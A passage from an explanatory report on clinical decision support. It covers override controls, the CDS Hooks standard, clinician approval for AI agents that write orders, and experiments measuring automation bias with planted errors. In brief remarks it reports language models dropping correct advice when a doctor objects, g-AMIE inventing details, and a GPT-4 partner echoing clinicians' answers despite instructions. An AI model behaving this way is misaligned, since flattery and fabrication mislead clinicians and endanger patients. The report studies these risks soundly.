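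| Soft stop with a reason | The doctor must give a reason to continue | The doctor | The reason and any comment | Up to a minute |
| Hard stop | The software blocks the order until a condition is met | Whoever can meet the condition | The blocked order and how the block ended | Minutes to days |
| Second-clinician approval | A pharmacist or senior doctor must agree | The second clinician | Both names, decisions and times | Minutes to hours |
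| Suspension | The hospital switches the tool off for all patients | A manager or safety lead on duty | Who suspended it, when and why | None, but correct warnings disappear too |

The weakest controls take almost no time but leave little evidence. If a doctor signs an order with an advisory message beside it, the log doesn't show whether the doctor considered the message or even saw it. An acknowledgement shows that the doctor closed the message, though perhaps without reading it. Requiring a reason gives reviewers something to check, but a busy doctor may pick the first one on the list.

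Requiring doctors to acknowledge a suggestion or give a reason for overriding it is a soft stop, because they still make the final decision. Requiring a second clinician's approval takes that decision away from them, but it can be safer than a hard stop. The second clinician, such as a pharmacist, can make an exception for an unusual patient that a hard stop's fixed conditions would not allow.

Suspension is for faults that affect many patients. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine in different units and the software misreads the numbers, clinicians might have to override the same false warning for every patient. Clinicians will often notice such a fault first, so they need a quick way to report it, and someone on duty at night needs the authority to switch the tool off. The hospital also needs a list of the patients the fault may already have affected.

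A tool can also vary the strength of its controls from case to case. A later section describes a traffic-light interface in Kenya that does this.

### Ways to question a suggestion

A doctor who is unsure about a suggestion needs an option besides accepting or overriding it. One option is to open the guideline passage behind the suggestion, along with the surrounding text and the guideline's edition. A citation may not support the advice, as happened with Ferber and colleagues' cancer agent, and a doctor can discover this only by reading the source.

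For a scan, the software can mark the region that most influenced the image model's score. If the model is meant to detect clots in arteries and the software marks a rib, the radiologist has good reason to distrust the result. A mark on the correct artery is a weaker reason to trust it, because the model may have classified a flaw in the image as a clot. A clot that the model missed may have no mark, so the radiologist still has to read the whole scan.

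If an input is wrong, the doctor should be able to enter the right value and rerun the suggestion, in effect a replay during care. Changing the mislabelled 0.9 to 1.9 would remove dabigatran from Mrs. Lind's options before the laboratory had corrected its report. The software should label the new value as the doctor's entry and leave the laboratory's result unchanged. It should also store every run, because a doctor in a hurry could try different values until a warning disappeared.

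The doctor can ask for alternatives, or ask which missing result would change the advice. A language model may abandon a correct suggestion simply because the doctor objects, a tendency called sycophancy. The doctor therefore learns little about the patient when the answer changes after "are you sure?", though a change after the doctor supplies a new fact may be informative.

### One order in CDS Hooks

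*CDS Hooks* is a standard for connecting decision support software to electronic health records. It comes from HL7, which develops standards for exchanging health data. The current version, 2.0.1, has trial-use status. According to HL7's *Change Log*, version 3.0 is largely final and in ballot.

A hook is a point in the clinician's work when the health record calls the decision support software. The most useful hook for prescriptions is probably "order-sign". According to HL7's *Order Sign*, it fires when the clinician is ready to sign, so the order already has a dose and route but is still a draft.

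The health record sends a request that identifies the user, the patient and the draft orders. It can include data that the software specified in advance, such as the latest creatinine. The software replies with one or more cards. Each card must have a summary under 140 characters, a source and a level of urgency ("info", "warning" or "critical"). It may also propose changes to the order, provide links and list reasons for overriding the advice. Afterwards, the health record can send a feedback message that reports what the clinician did.

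For Mrs. Lind, the main contents might be:

| Message | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request from the health record | Hook: order-sign. Draft order: dabigatran. Data: age 74, weight 60 kg, creatinine 1.9 mg/dL today |
| Card from the software | Urgency: warning. Summary: "Creatinine clearance about 25 mL/min, below this hospital's dabigatran limit of 30." Source: hospital dosing rule. Proposed change: delete the draft order. Override reasons: "Result may be wrong", "Specialist advised it", "Patient already takes it" |
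| Feedback from the health record | Outcome: overridden. Reason: "Result may be wrong". Comment: "Lab phoned, possible sample mix-up. Repeat sent, hold first dose until back." Time: 14:32 |

The card does not block the order. Even a "critical" card need not block it, because the health record software controls how the card is displayed. A 2018 ballot version called this level "hard-stop", and HL7 renamed it "critical" for version 1.0.

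If the record had contained the mislabelled 0.9, the software would have returned an empty list of cards, and the doctor would have seen nothing, just as for a patient with healthy kidneys. If the software cannot obtain data it needs, the standard requires it to return an error instead of an empty list. The hospital should make that error visible, because otherwise the doctor cannot tell a failed check from one that found no problem.

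HL7 recommends that software respond in about half a second. Rule-based software can do this easily, but the diagnostic agents from the previous section were all slower. A slow system would have to prepare its advice before the doctor signs, and the patient's results might change in the meantime. HL7 lists outdated patient data as a safety risk and recommends that health record systems remove old cards when new ones arrive.

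### What the feedback leaves out

The feedback message has only two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden". If the doctor neither accepts nor dismisses a card, the health record sends nothing. Suppose doctors accept 10 of 100 cards, dismiss 30 and ignore 60. The feedback gives an override rate of 75% (30 of 40), although doctors did not follow 90% of the cards. Such differences complicate comparisons between the override rates in a later section. The message also has no outcome for advice that the doctor accepted and then changed, and it doesn't include which drug the patient received.

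Coded override reasons are quick to enter and easy to count. A sudden rise in "Result may be wrong" could alert a hospital to a laboratory fault within a day. HL7 does not prescribe a standard set of reasons. The software supplies a list and the hospital can add to it, so two hospitals can compare their counts only if their lists match.

Free text can record what the list does not anticipate, such as which result the doctor doubts, why, and what they plan to do about it. In Mrs. Lind's case, someone reading only the code could conclude that her doctor dismissed a kidney warning and prescribed a dangerous drug. The comment adds that she should not receive the drug until the repeat result is back, which makes the override much easier to defend.

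The doctor's comment goes to the decision support software, and the nurse who gives the drug may never see it, so the instruction to hold the first dose must also be in the order. Comments also take time to write and review, and they may contain private details that go to an outside company. A sensible compromise is to require a code and make the comment optional unless the doctor chooses "other".

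### The trial of a nearly hard stop

Making alerts harder to override is an obvious remedy for alert fatigue. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this approach in a randomized trial published in 2010. Their alert warned against combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which raises the risk of bleeding.

The alert, which Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order, and a clinician who wanted both drugs had to confirm the need in a deliberately inconvenient way. Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either this alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

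The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had received necessary treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, but Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had initially rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so clearly better that using the pharmacist intervention as a control would be unethical.

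At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have produced the desired response. The stronger stop therefore prevented about 85 reorders, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of those patients would have bled, which the prescribing figures don't show. If, hypothetically, 2% would have had a serious bleed, the alert prevented fewer than two.

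Even the effect on prescribing is uncertain because of the 10-minute limit. A clinician could have reordered the drug later, as many emergency physicians in Seoul did, and a pharmacist's call may take longer than 10 minutes to change an order.

A hard stop also affects patients for whom the order is right. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year received both drugs at two of its hospitals, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. If 95% of a hospital's alerts are correct, turning them into hard stops wrongly delays 5 of every 100 orders stopped. At the 16% positive predictive value in the earlier embolism example, hard stops would wrongly delay 84 of every 100.

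The harm from a delay also depends on what the stop blocks. A hard stop on dabigatran alone would do Mrs. Lind little harm if her doctor could order heparin immediately. A hard stop on every anticoagulant until today's kidney result arrived could leave her clot untreated for hours. A hospital that uses hard stops should therefore offer an alternative treatment on the same screen and provide an emergency bypass. It should also alert someone if a patient with a blocked order remains untreated.

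### When an agent can write orders

So far, the doctor has written the order and the software has commented on it, but an agent with access to the ordering system could write the order itself. In the 2026 opinion article *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic call the distinction between recommending an action and executing it critical. They would let agents gather information and do preparatory work but require a clinician's explicit approval for high-impact actions.

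CDS Hooks supports both changes that a clinician must accept and changes that can be applied without asking. A card can suggest creating, changing or deleting an order, and the change takes effect if the clinician selects it. A single suggestion can include several actions, and selecting it applies them all, so a doctor who accepts "replace dabigatran with heparin" might also order blood tests without noticing. The standard also allows "system actions", which do not appear on a card. The health record system may apply these without asking the clinician, or it may reject them.

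The need for approval depends largely on how completely the hospital can undo the action:

| Agent's action | Reasonable approval | What reversal can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the latest creatinine | None, with an entry in the log | Nothing to reverse |
| Order a repeat blood test | Standing permission, with a daily limit | Full reversal until someone draws the blood |
| Add a sentence to the discharge letter | A clinician signs the letter | Correction of the original, but not of copies already sent |
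| Start dabigatran | A doctor approves the drug and dose | Cancellation of later doses only |
| Stop heparin | A doctor approves | A restart, but the patient has missed some treatment |

Stopping a drug needs as much care as starting one, even though a deletion may look harmless in the software.

Approval should apply only to the exact action the doctor saw. If the doctor approves a heparin dose for a weight of 60 kg and the agent then finds a newer weight and changes the dose, the software should require a new approval. It should also require one if an important result arrives between approval and execution.

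Reversing an order also requires following up on everything that resulted from it. If Mrs. Lind's doctor cancels dabigatran after the first dose, the nurse and the pharmacy need to know, and any letter that mentions the drug needs correcting. The audit record should keep the original order and add the cancellation as a new entry, because deleting the order would hide the dose she received.

### Guardrailed AMIE

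*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google test in which a physician had to approve medical advice before the patient received it. The researchers modified AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat. Their version, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), takes the patient's history but leaves any individual diagnosis or treatment advice to a physician, who reviews the case later.

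The system has three agents built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. A dialogue agent takes the patient's history, asks further questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, and checks its summary with the patient. A guardrail agent screens each reply for individual medical advice and can revise it up to three times. A third agent then writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient.

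The physician reviews the note and draft message in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which Vedadi and colleagues designed with 10 physicians. The interface shows them beside the full conversation. The physician can edit both, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. This resembles the existing practice of having a senior physician co-sign orders.

Vedadi and colleagues describe two services that involve the physician at different points than g-AMIE does. With Mo, a doctor must rate each of the chat agent's replies within 15 minutes. At K Health, clinicians review a chatbot's interview and then speak to the patient themselves. A doctor who follows the chat can stop a bad conversation early but has to be available while it happens. With g-AMIE, the doctor can review cases at any time, but the patient has to wait for an answer.

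In the test, actors presented each of 60 simulated cases to g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human groups also had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the outcome.

| Measure (% of cases) | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
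|---|---|---|---|
| No individual medical advice during the interview | 90.0 | 91.7 | 71.7 |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3 | 93.3 | 80.0 |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by a language model | 81.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Overall quality rated favourably after review | 68.3 | 43.3 | 35.0 |

These results do not show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians in ordinary care. Clinicians normally examine patients and discuss a diagnosis with them, and the human groups had no training in this unusual way of working. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities.

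There is only weak evidence that the reviewing physicians improved the output. Their edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Across all cases, the edits did not improve the diagnoses or treatment plans by a statistically significant amount. The independent raters considered the physician's decision appropriate in half of the g-AMIE cases. When they disagreed with it, they mostly thought the notes needed different edits.

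These ratings may understate how useful the edits were. In the cases the researchers examined closely, the physicians consistently corrected details g-AMIE had invented. They also shortened its long notes, added tests and arranged more urgent care. Reviewers and raters may have disagreed about what a good note should contain, and the diagnosis ratings might not reflect a shorter message or a useful safety warning.

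High acceptance does not show that the suggestions were accurate either. The leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 of the 60 cases, but the physicians withheld only 4 messages, so at least 7 patients with a wrong leading diagnosis would have received one. Some of those messages may still have been safe, because the correct diagnosis was elsewhere on the list in 6 of the 11 cases and the physician could edit the text before sending.

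Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, and the comparison excludes the follow-up consultations that some patients would need. Interviews with seven of the reviewing physicians showed that checking and editing the notes took considerable effort. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' cases, probably because its notes were longer. If a hospital used the time saved to give each physician more cases, the reviews could become less careful.

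## Experiments that give clinicians right and wrong advice

In the g-AMIE test, physicians approved at least seven messages for patients whose leading diagnosis was wrong. That figure doesn't show whether the drafts misled them, because they might have made the same mistakes alone. Researchers can find out by deciding in advance which advice will be wrong and having clinicians judge the same cases with correct advice, incorrect advice or none.

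### Errors that clinicians would have made anyway

Suppose 300 doctors choose an anticoagulant for Mrs. Lind on paper, with her correct creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL. The researchers divide them at random into three groups (the numbers are for illustration):

| Advice | Doctors who choose dabigatran |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 100 |
| Correct: avoid dabigatran | 5 of 100 |
| Wrong: start dabigatran | 50 of 100 |

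Of the 100 doctors who receive wrong advice, 50 agree with it, but about 20 of them would have chosen dabigatran anyway, so the wrong advice causes about 30 errors. Without the unadvised group, the researchers could only compare the 50 errors made with wrong advice to the 5 made with correct advice. That difference of 45 combines the roughly 30 errors that wrong advice causes with the roughly 15 that correct advice prevents.

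In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. A diagnostic assistant analysed every conversation, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only 140 of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Much of the apparent acceptance of wrong suggestions was therefore probably coincidence, because the same cases misled both the physicians and the software. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so the study does not establish whether seeing wrong suggestions misled any of the physicians.

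The assistant did help overall. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison favours the assistant because physicians without it could not look anything up. One author is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. In an exploratory analysis of the easiest quarter of cases, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with the assistant.

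### Planted errors and AI-trained physicians

A trial in Pakistan tested whether physicians who have learned about the weaknesses of language models still accept the models' errors. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who took part between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references.

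The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and another 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
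|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points corresponds to about 23 points on the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

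The course did not fully protect the physicians. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

It also had no group without AI. The control group's advice was correct, so the trial compares flawed AI advice with good AI advice and does not show whether physicians would do better without either. That depends on how often the advice is wrong. If R is the average score with right advice, W the score with wrong advice and e the share of advice that is wrong, then:

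Average score with AI = (1 − e) × R + e × W

AI advice raises the average score as long as e is below (R − U) ÷ (R − W), where U is the score without AI. In the trial, R was about 85 and W about 62. If these physicians would have scored 75 unaided, the advice would raise the average until 43% of it was wrong. If they would have scored 84, it would start to lower the average once 4% was wrong. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much wrong advice would cancel the benefit. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally serious and that physicians check advice just as carefully when errors are rare.

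### Wrong suggestions in imaging

In the best-known imaging experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which expresses how suspicious a breast image is. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

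Two newer experiments also compared readers with different levels of training. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases. Each case described imaging findings in words and included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was sometimes deliberately wrong.

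| Task | Readers | Comparison | With wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a mammogram correctly | Inexperienced | 79.7% (correct suggestion) | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% (correct suggestion) | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% (correct suggestion) | 45.5% |
| Call a scan without an aneurysm unremarkable | Inexperienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% (no AI) | 46.7% |
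| | Very experienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 63.3% |
| Choose the right next step from a written breast case | Early-stage residents | 77.3% (correct estimate) | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% (correct estimate) | 89.3% |

Experience helped in all three experiments, but in the mammography experiment even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly after a wrong suggestion. The written breast cases were probably easier to check because they already stated the findings and the wrong risk estimates differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, which would fit this pattern. A hospital should not conclude from the advanced residents' results that its senior radiologists will catch subtle errors on real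 images.

Residents sometimes followed estimates they doubted. The early-stage residents rated their confidence in wrong estimates at a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for correct ones. But when the AI gave a low risk for a cancer, they chose the right next step in only 48% of cases, down from 92%.

The size of the effect in mammography is uncertain. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, so the fall from about 80% includes the loss of correct advice as well as the effect of wrong advice. The other two experiments were small. Each percentage for the aneurysm scans is based on 30 readings, and the standard for the breast cases was the consensus of two radiologists.

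### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Radiologists can check a mark that an AI tool places in error, but they have no mark to check when the tool misses a cancer. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham compared these two kinds of error with a commercial mammography tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Ten readers read the images without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The 60 cases analyzed included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 normal images on which it marked something as suspicious.

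On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images (0.44 per second instead of 0.47). On the normal images with false marks, however, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that readers can dismiss false marks but are vulnerable when marks are missing. They advise developers to set thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers. But both changes in the readers' decisions were towards recalling fewer women for further tests. The readers may have become more reluctant to recall women in the second round for another reason, such as having just practised on a difficult set of images. The readers' results on the 26 cancers that the tool did mark would help to settle this, because a general reluctance to recall should lower sensitivity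 there too.

A lower threshold also slows reading because it produces more marks. Readers took 25 seconds over an image without marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more. In a screening programme where most women do not have cancer, the extra marks would add reading time to the images of many healthy women.

### A traffic light beside each recommendation

Thomas Dratsch suggested that showing the probability of each AI output could reduce automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). A 2026 follow-up to the Pakistan trial tested a similar remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice to both groups contained deliberate errors in three cases.

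One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic idea of how often it is wrong. The second was a rating of each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three language models of different families and shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

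This is a useful gain from a simple change to the screen, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show which one helped. It also does not show what happens when the traffic light is green but the advice is wrong. A physician who has learned to rely on the light might then check the advice less carefully than one without it.

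Testing with planted errors probably makes such a signal look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the three rating models were unlikely to make the same ones. In ordinary use, a wrong input such as Mrs. Lind's mislabelled creatinine could cause all four models to make the same error, and her doctor would see a green light beside dabigatran.

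The light would also behave differently if errors were rare. Suppose it turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and for 10% of correct ones:

| | Half of the advice is wrong | 5% of the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations with a red light, per 1,000 | 450 | 45 |
| Correct recommendations with a red light, per 1,000 | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 90% | 32% |
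| Share of green lights beside wrong advice | 10% | 0.6% |

In the first situation, which resembles the trial, physicians have good reason to stop at every red light. In the second, two out of three red lights are false alarms, and physicians could develop alert fatigue. A hospital would need to test the light with its own error rate before relying on it.

### Explanations and lists of diagnoses

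An explanation could help a clinician spot a mistake in the reasoning, or it could make a wrong answer more persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases that combined a short text with a CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's answer, right or wrong, in one of three formats.

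| Format of the answer | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct (%) | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | Radiologists who followed a wrong first diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75 | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31 |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65 | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80 |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80 | 12.2 | 30 |

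The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice errors. That may be true compared with the list of five diagnoses, but radiologists who saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation rejected wrong answers about as often as those who saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to follow correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning.

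The researchers tried to separate these effects, with mixed results. A regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but they found no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That restriction removes the influence of GPT-4's accuracy but also leaves fewer cases in which an effect could appear.

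The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. But in 3 of the 7 cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Radiologists may have taken the order as a strong recommendation. Presenting the diagnoses in random order would test this.

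Other evidence gives little reason to rely on explanations or general warnings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. The replay tests of written reasoning also showed that a convincing explanation may not describe what determined the model's output.

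### Advice before or after the clinician's own opinion

A doctor who sees the software's diagnosis first may anchor on it, so that their later judgments stay too close to it. Asking doctors to answer first should protect their independent judgment, but may also make them slower to accept a good correction. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows*, compared the two orders with 70 US clinicians and a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner.

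One group saw the AI's diagnoses and next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system. They could revise their answers after reading its response. In both groups, the system could also compare its answers with the clinician's, show where they differed and discuss the case.

| | Mean score (%) |
|---|---|
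| Clinicians before seeing the AI's opinion | 75 |
| AI's opinion second | 82 |
| AI's opinion first | 85 |
| AI alone | 87 |

Overall scores did not differ statistically significantly between the two orders. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the clinicians who saw the AI second, so some of their later improvement may be due to reviewing the case again rather than to the AI.

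Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so their results support showing it first only if the model is usually right. If seeing the advice first makes clinicians follow it more often, their scores will rise when the AI is better than they are and fall when it is worse. There was some sign of such a fall even when clinicians saw the advice later. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI, although scores rose in 52.

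Asking the clinician first also did not guarantee two independent opinions, because the clinician's answers could influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them and in 3% when it had not. This happened even though the model was instructed to disregard the clinician's answers. The size of the gap is uncertain, because 3% is oddly low for clinicians who had read the AI's list before answering. Software can easily prevent the clinician from influencing the model's initial opinion by storing that opinion before sharing the clinician's answer with the model and the model's opinion with the clinician.

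If a hospital stored the radiologist's first reading of each CT along with the software's score, it could also count how often the score led the radiologist to correct an error and how often it led them to make one.

### Conditional strategies for lung cancer

Most of the experiments so far use cases with one right diagnosis. Treatment decisions often have several reasonable answers, and the best one may depend on a test result that has not arrived. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested MedGPT Clinical Explorer, a system for such decisions. It produces a conditional strategy, which sets out several treatments, the conditions that must be met before each can start, and what to do if they are not met.

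One example is a 68-year-old with scarred lungs who needs continuous oxygen and whose cancer may have returned after surgery. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, provided tests confirmed the recurrence and showed that the lungs could tolerate treatment. Otherwise, the plan changed to lighter radiotherapy for symptoms or to supportive care.

To score such plans, 20 chief physicians from six specialties wrote six requirements for each of 40 real cases. Each plan was scored from 0 to 100 on how fully it met them. Then 250 physicians from 98 institutions each wrote plans for nine cases: three unaided, three with reference material retrieved by the software, and three with the full system. Both kinds of support used the same knowledge base.

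| Support | Adjusted mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| Retrieved reference material | 61.1 |
| Full system | 66.3 |

The retrieval group is a valuable control because, without it, Wang and colleagues could have credited the whole gain over unaided work to the conditional strategies. Physicians who received only reference material showed about 60% of that gain, and the strategies added another 5.2 points.

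When the system wrote its own plans in the format the physicians used, it scored 19 points higher than the physicians who had its help. The physicians evidently left out much of what it offered. They may have overlooked that advice or rejected it for good reasons. The study did not record which parts they read, adopted, changed or rejected, so it cannot show whether they reviewed the advice well.

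The score is also an imperfect measure of a good plan. Plans that two surgeons rated as more acceptable tended to score higher, but when the researchers deleted relevant content from 36 plans, the score fell for 20 and rose for 15. AI models did the main scoring, and the team had already used all of the cases during development or evaluation. Several authors also work for the company that makes the system.

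Wang and colleagues did not plant errors, although the system made some of its own. At least one of three AI judges flagged a contradiction, a wrong connection or an omission in 12 of its 40 full plans. A follow-up could give physicians plans in which one condition is wrong, such as a lung-function limit that is too low, and count how many correct it. Conditions might make errors easier to find, because physicians can check each one separately, but they could also make a plan look so thorough that physicians don't check it.

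### What vignettes leave out

Researchers choose how often the advice is wrong in these experiments. It was wrong in 3 of 6 cases in Pakistan and in 12 of 40 in the mammography experiment. They need many errors to measure how participants respond, but participants who notice several may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. If a hospital's system is wrong once in 100 cases, its doctors might check less, and each error would be more likely to go unnoticed, although the total harm could still be smaller because there are fewer errors. Researchers therefore can't estimate how many errors a hospital's doctors would accept by simply multiplying the acceptance rate from an experiment by the hospital's error rate.

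Vignettes also present the relevant facts already organized. A doctor treating Mrs. Lind would have to find the old eGFR, notice that it conflicts with today's, and decide whether to repeat the test. The simulated consultations in Madrid were closer to real practice because physicians had to ask for the history themselves, but they could not order laboratory tests or scans.

Participants usually work without interruption. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, with no other patients waiting. A busy doctor might accept a suggestion to save time, but a doctor in a hospital can also return to the patient an hour later or wait for another result, and then change the plan.

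Nobody is harmed when a participant gets a vignette wrong, and it is unclear how this affects whether participants accept the advice. Responsibility for a real patient could make doctors check more, or make them reluctant to contradict software that a colleague might later cite against them. Clinicians also accept wrong advice outside experiments. The commentary *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. About 10% of the cases led to unnecessary treatment with anticoagulants or drugs for the heart rhythm.

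Finally, most experiments record what one clinician decides alone. In a hospital, a pharmacist might question Mrs. Lind's dabigatran before a nurse gives it, and stop a doctor's error from reaching her. But the same wrong creatinine result could mislead the pharmacist too. An experiment could test this by giving the doctor and pharmacist the same wrong advice in some cases and different information in others.

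## Alert volume and overrides in hospital logs

Hospital logs show how doctors respond to the same kinds of alert day after day, with real patients waiting, which vignette experiments cannot do. Researchers count the alerts and overrides in the log, then reviewers judge a sample of the overrides against the patients' charts. The results can vary greatly depending on what the researchers count and how the reviewers judge it.

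### What counts as one override

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) analysed every medication alert at two hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017. Clinicians ordered 5.1 million medications, received 4.4 million alerts and overrode 95.2% of them. Orders produced about 0.4 alerts each for outpatients and about 3.2 for inpatients.

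Almost 80% of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug. Some of these came from ordinary prescriptions. To prescribe 9 mg of warfarin, for example, a doctor has to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software may flag them as duplicates. If the doctor dismisses three such alerts, the log shows three overrides for one decision. The override rate per prescription could therefore differ from the rate per alert.

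The override rate also depends on how an override is defined. An earlier study by Park and colleagues at their hospital in Seoul used only the log and found a rate of 61.9%. Their later chart review found 92.9%. The review included 182 alerts that the log recorded as heeded, and the totals imply that doctors placed the same order again within 48 hours in at least 155 of these cases. Re-orders explain only part of the difference, because the hospital had also changed its alert database and the later study selected alerts that doctors often overrode.

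### What counts as an appropriate override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* is a 2020 review of 23 studies, whose average override rates ran from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate varied even more:

| Alert type | Override rate (%) | Appropriate overrides (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95 | 63–100 |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96 | 0–95 |
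| Dose | 82–97 | 44–89 |
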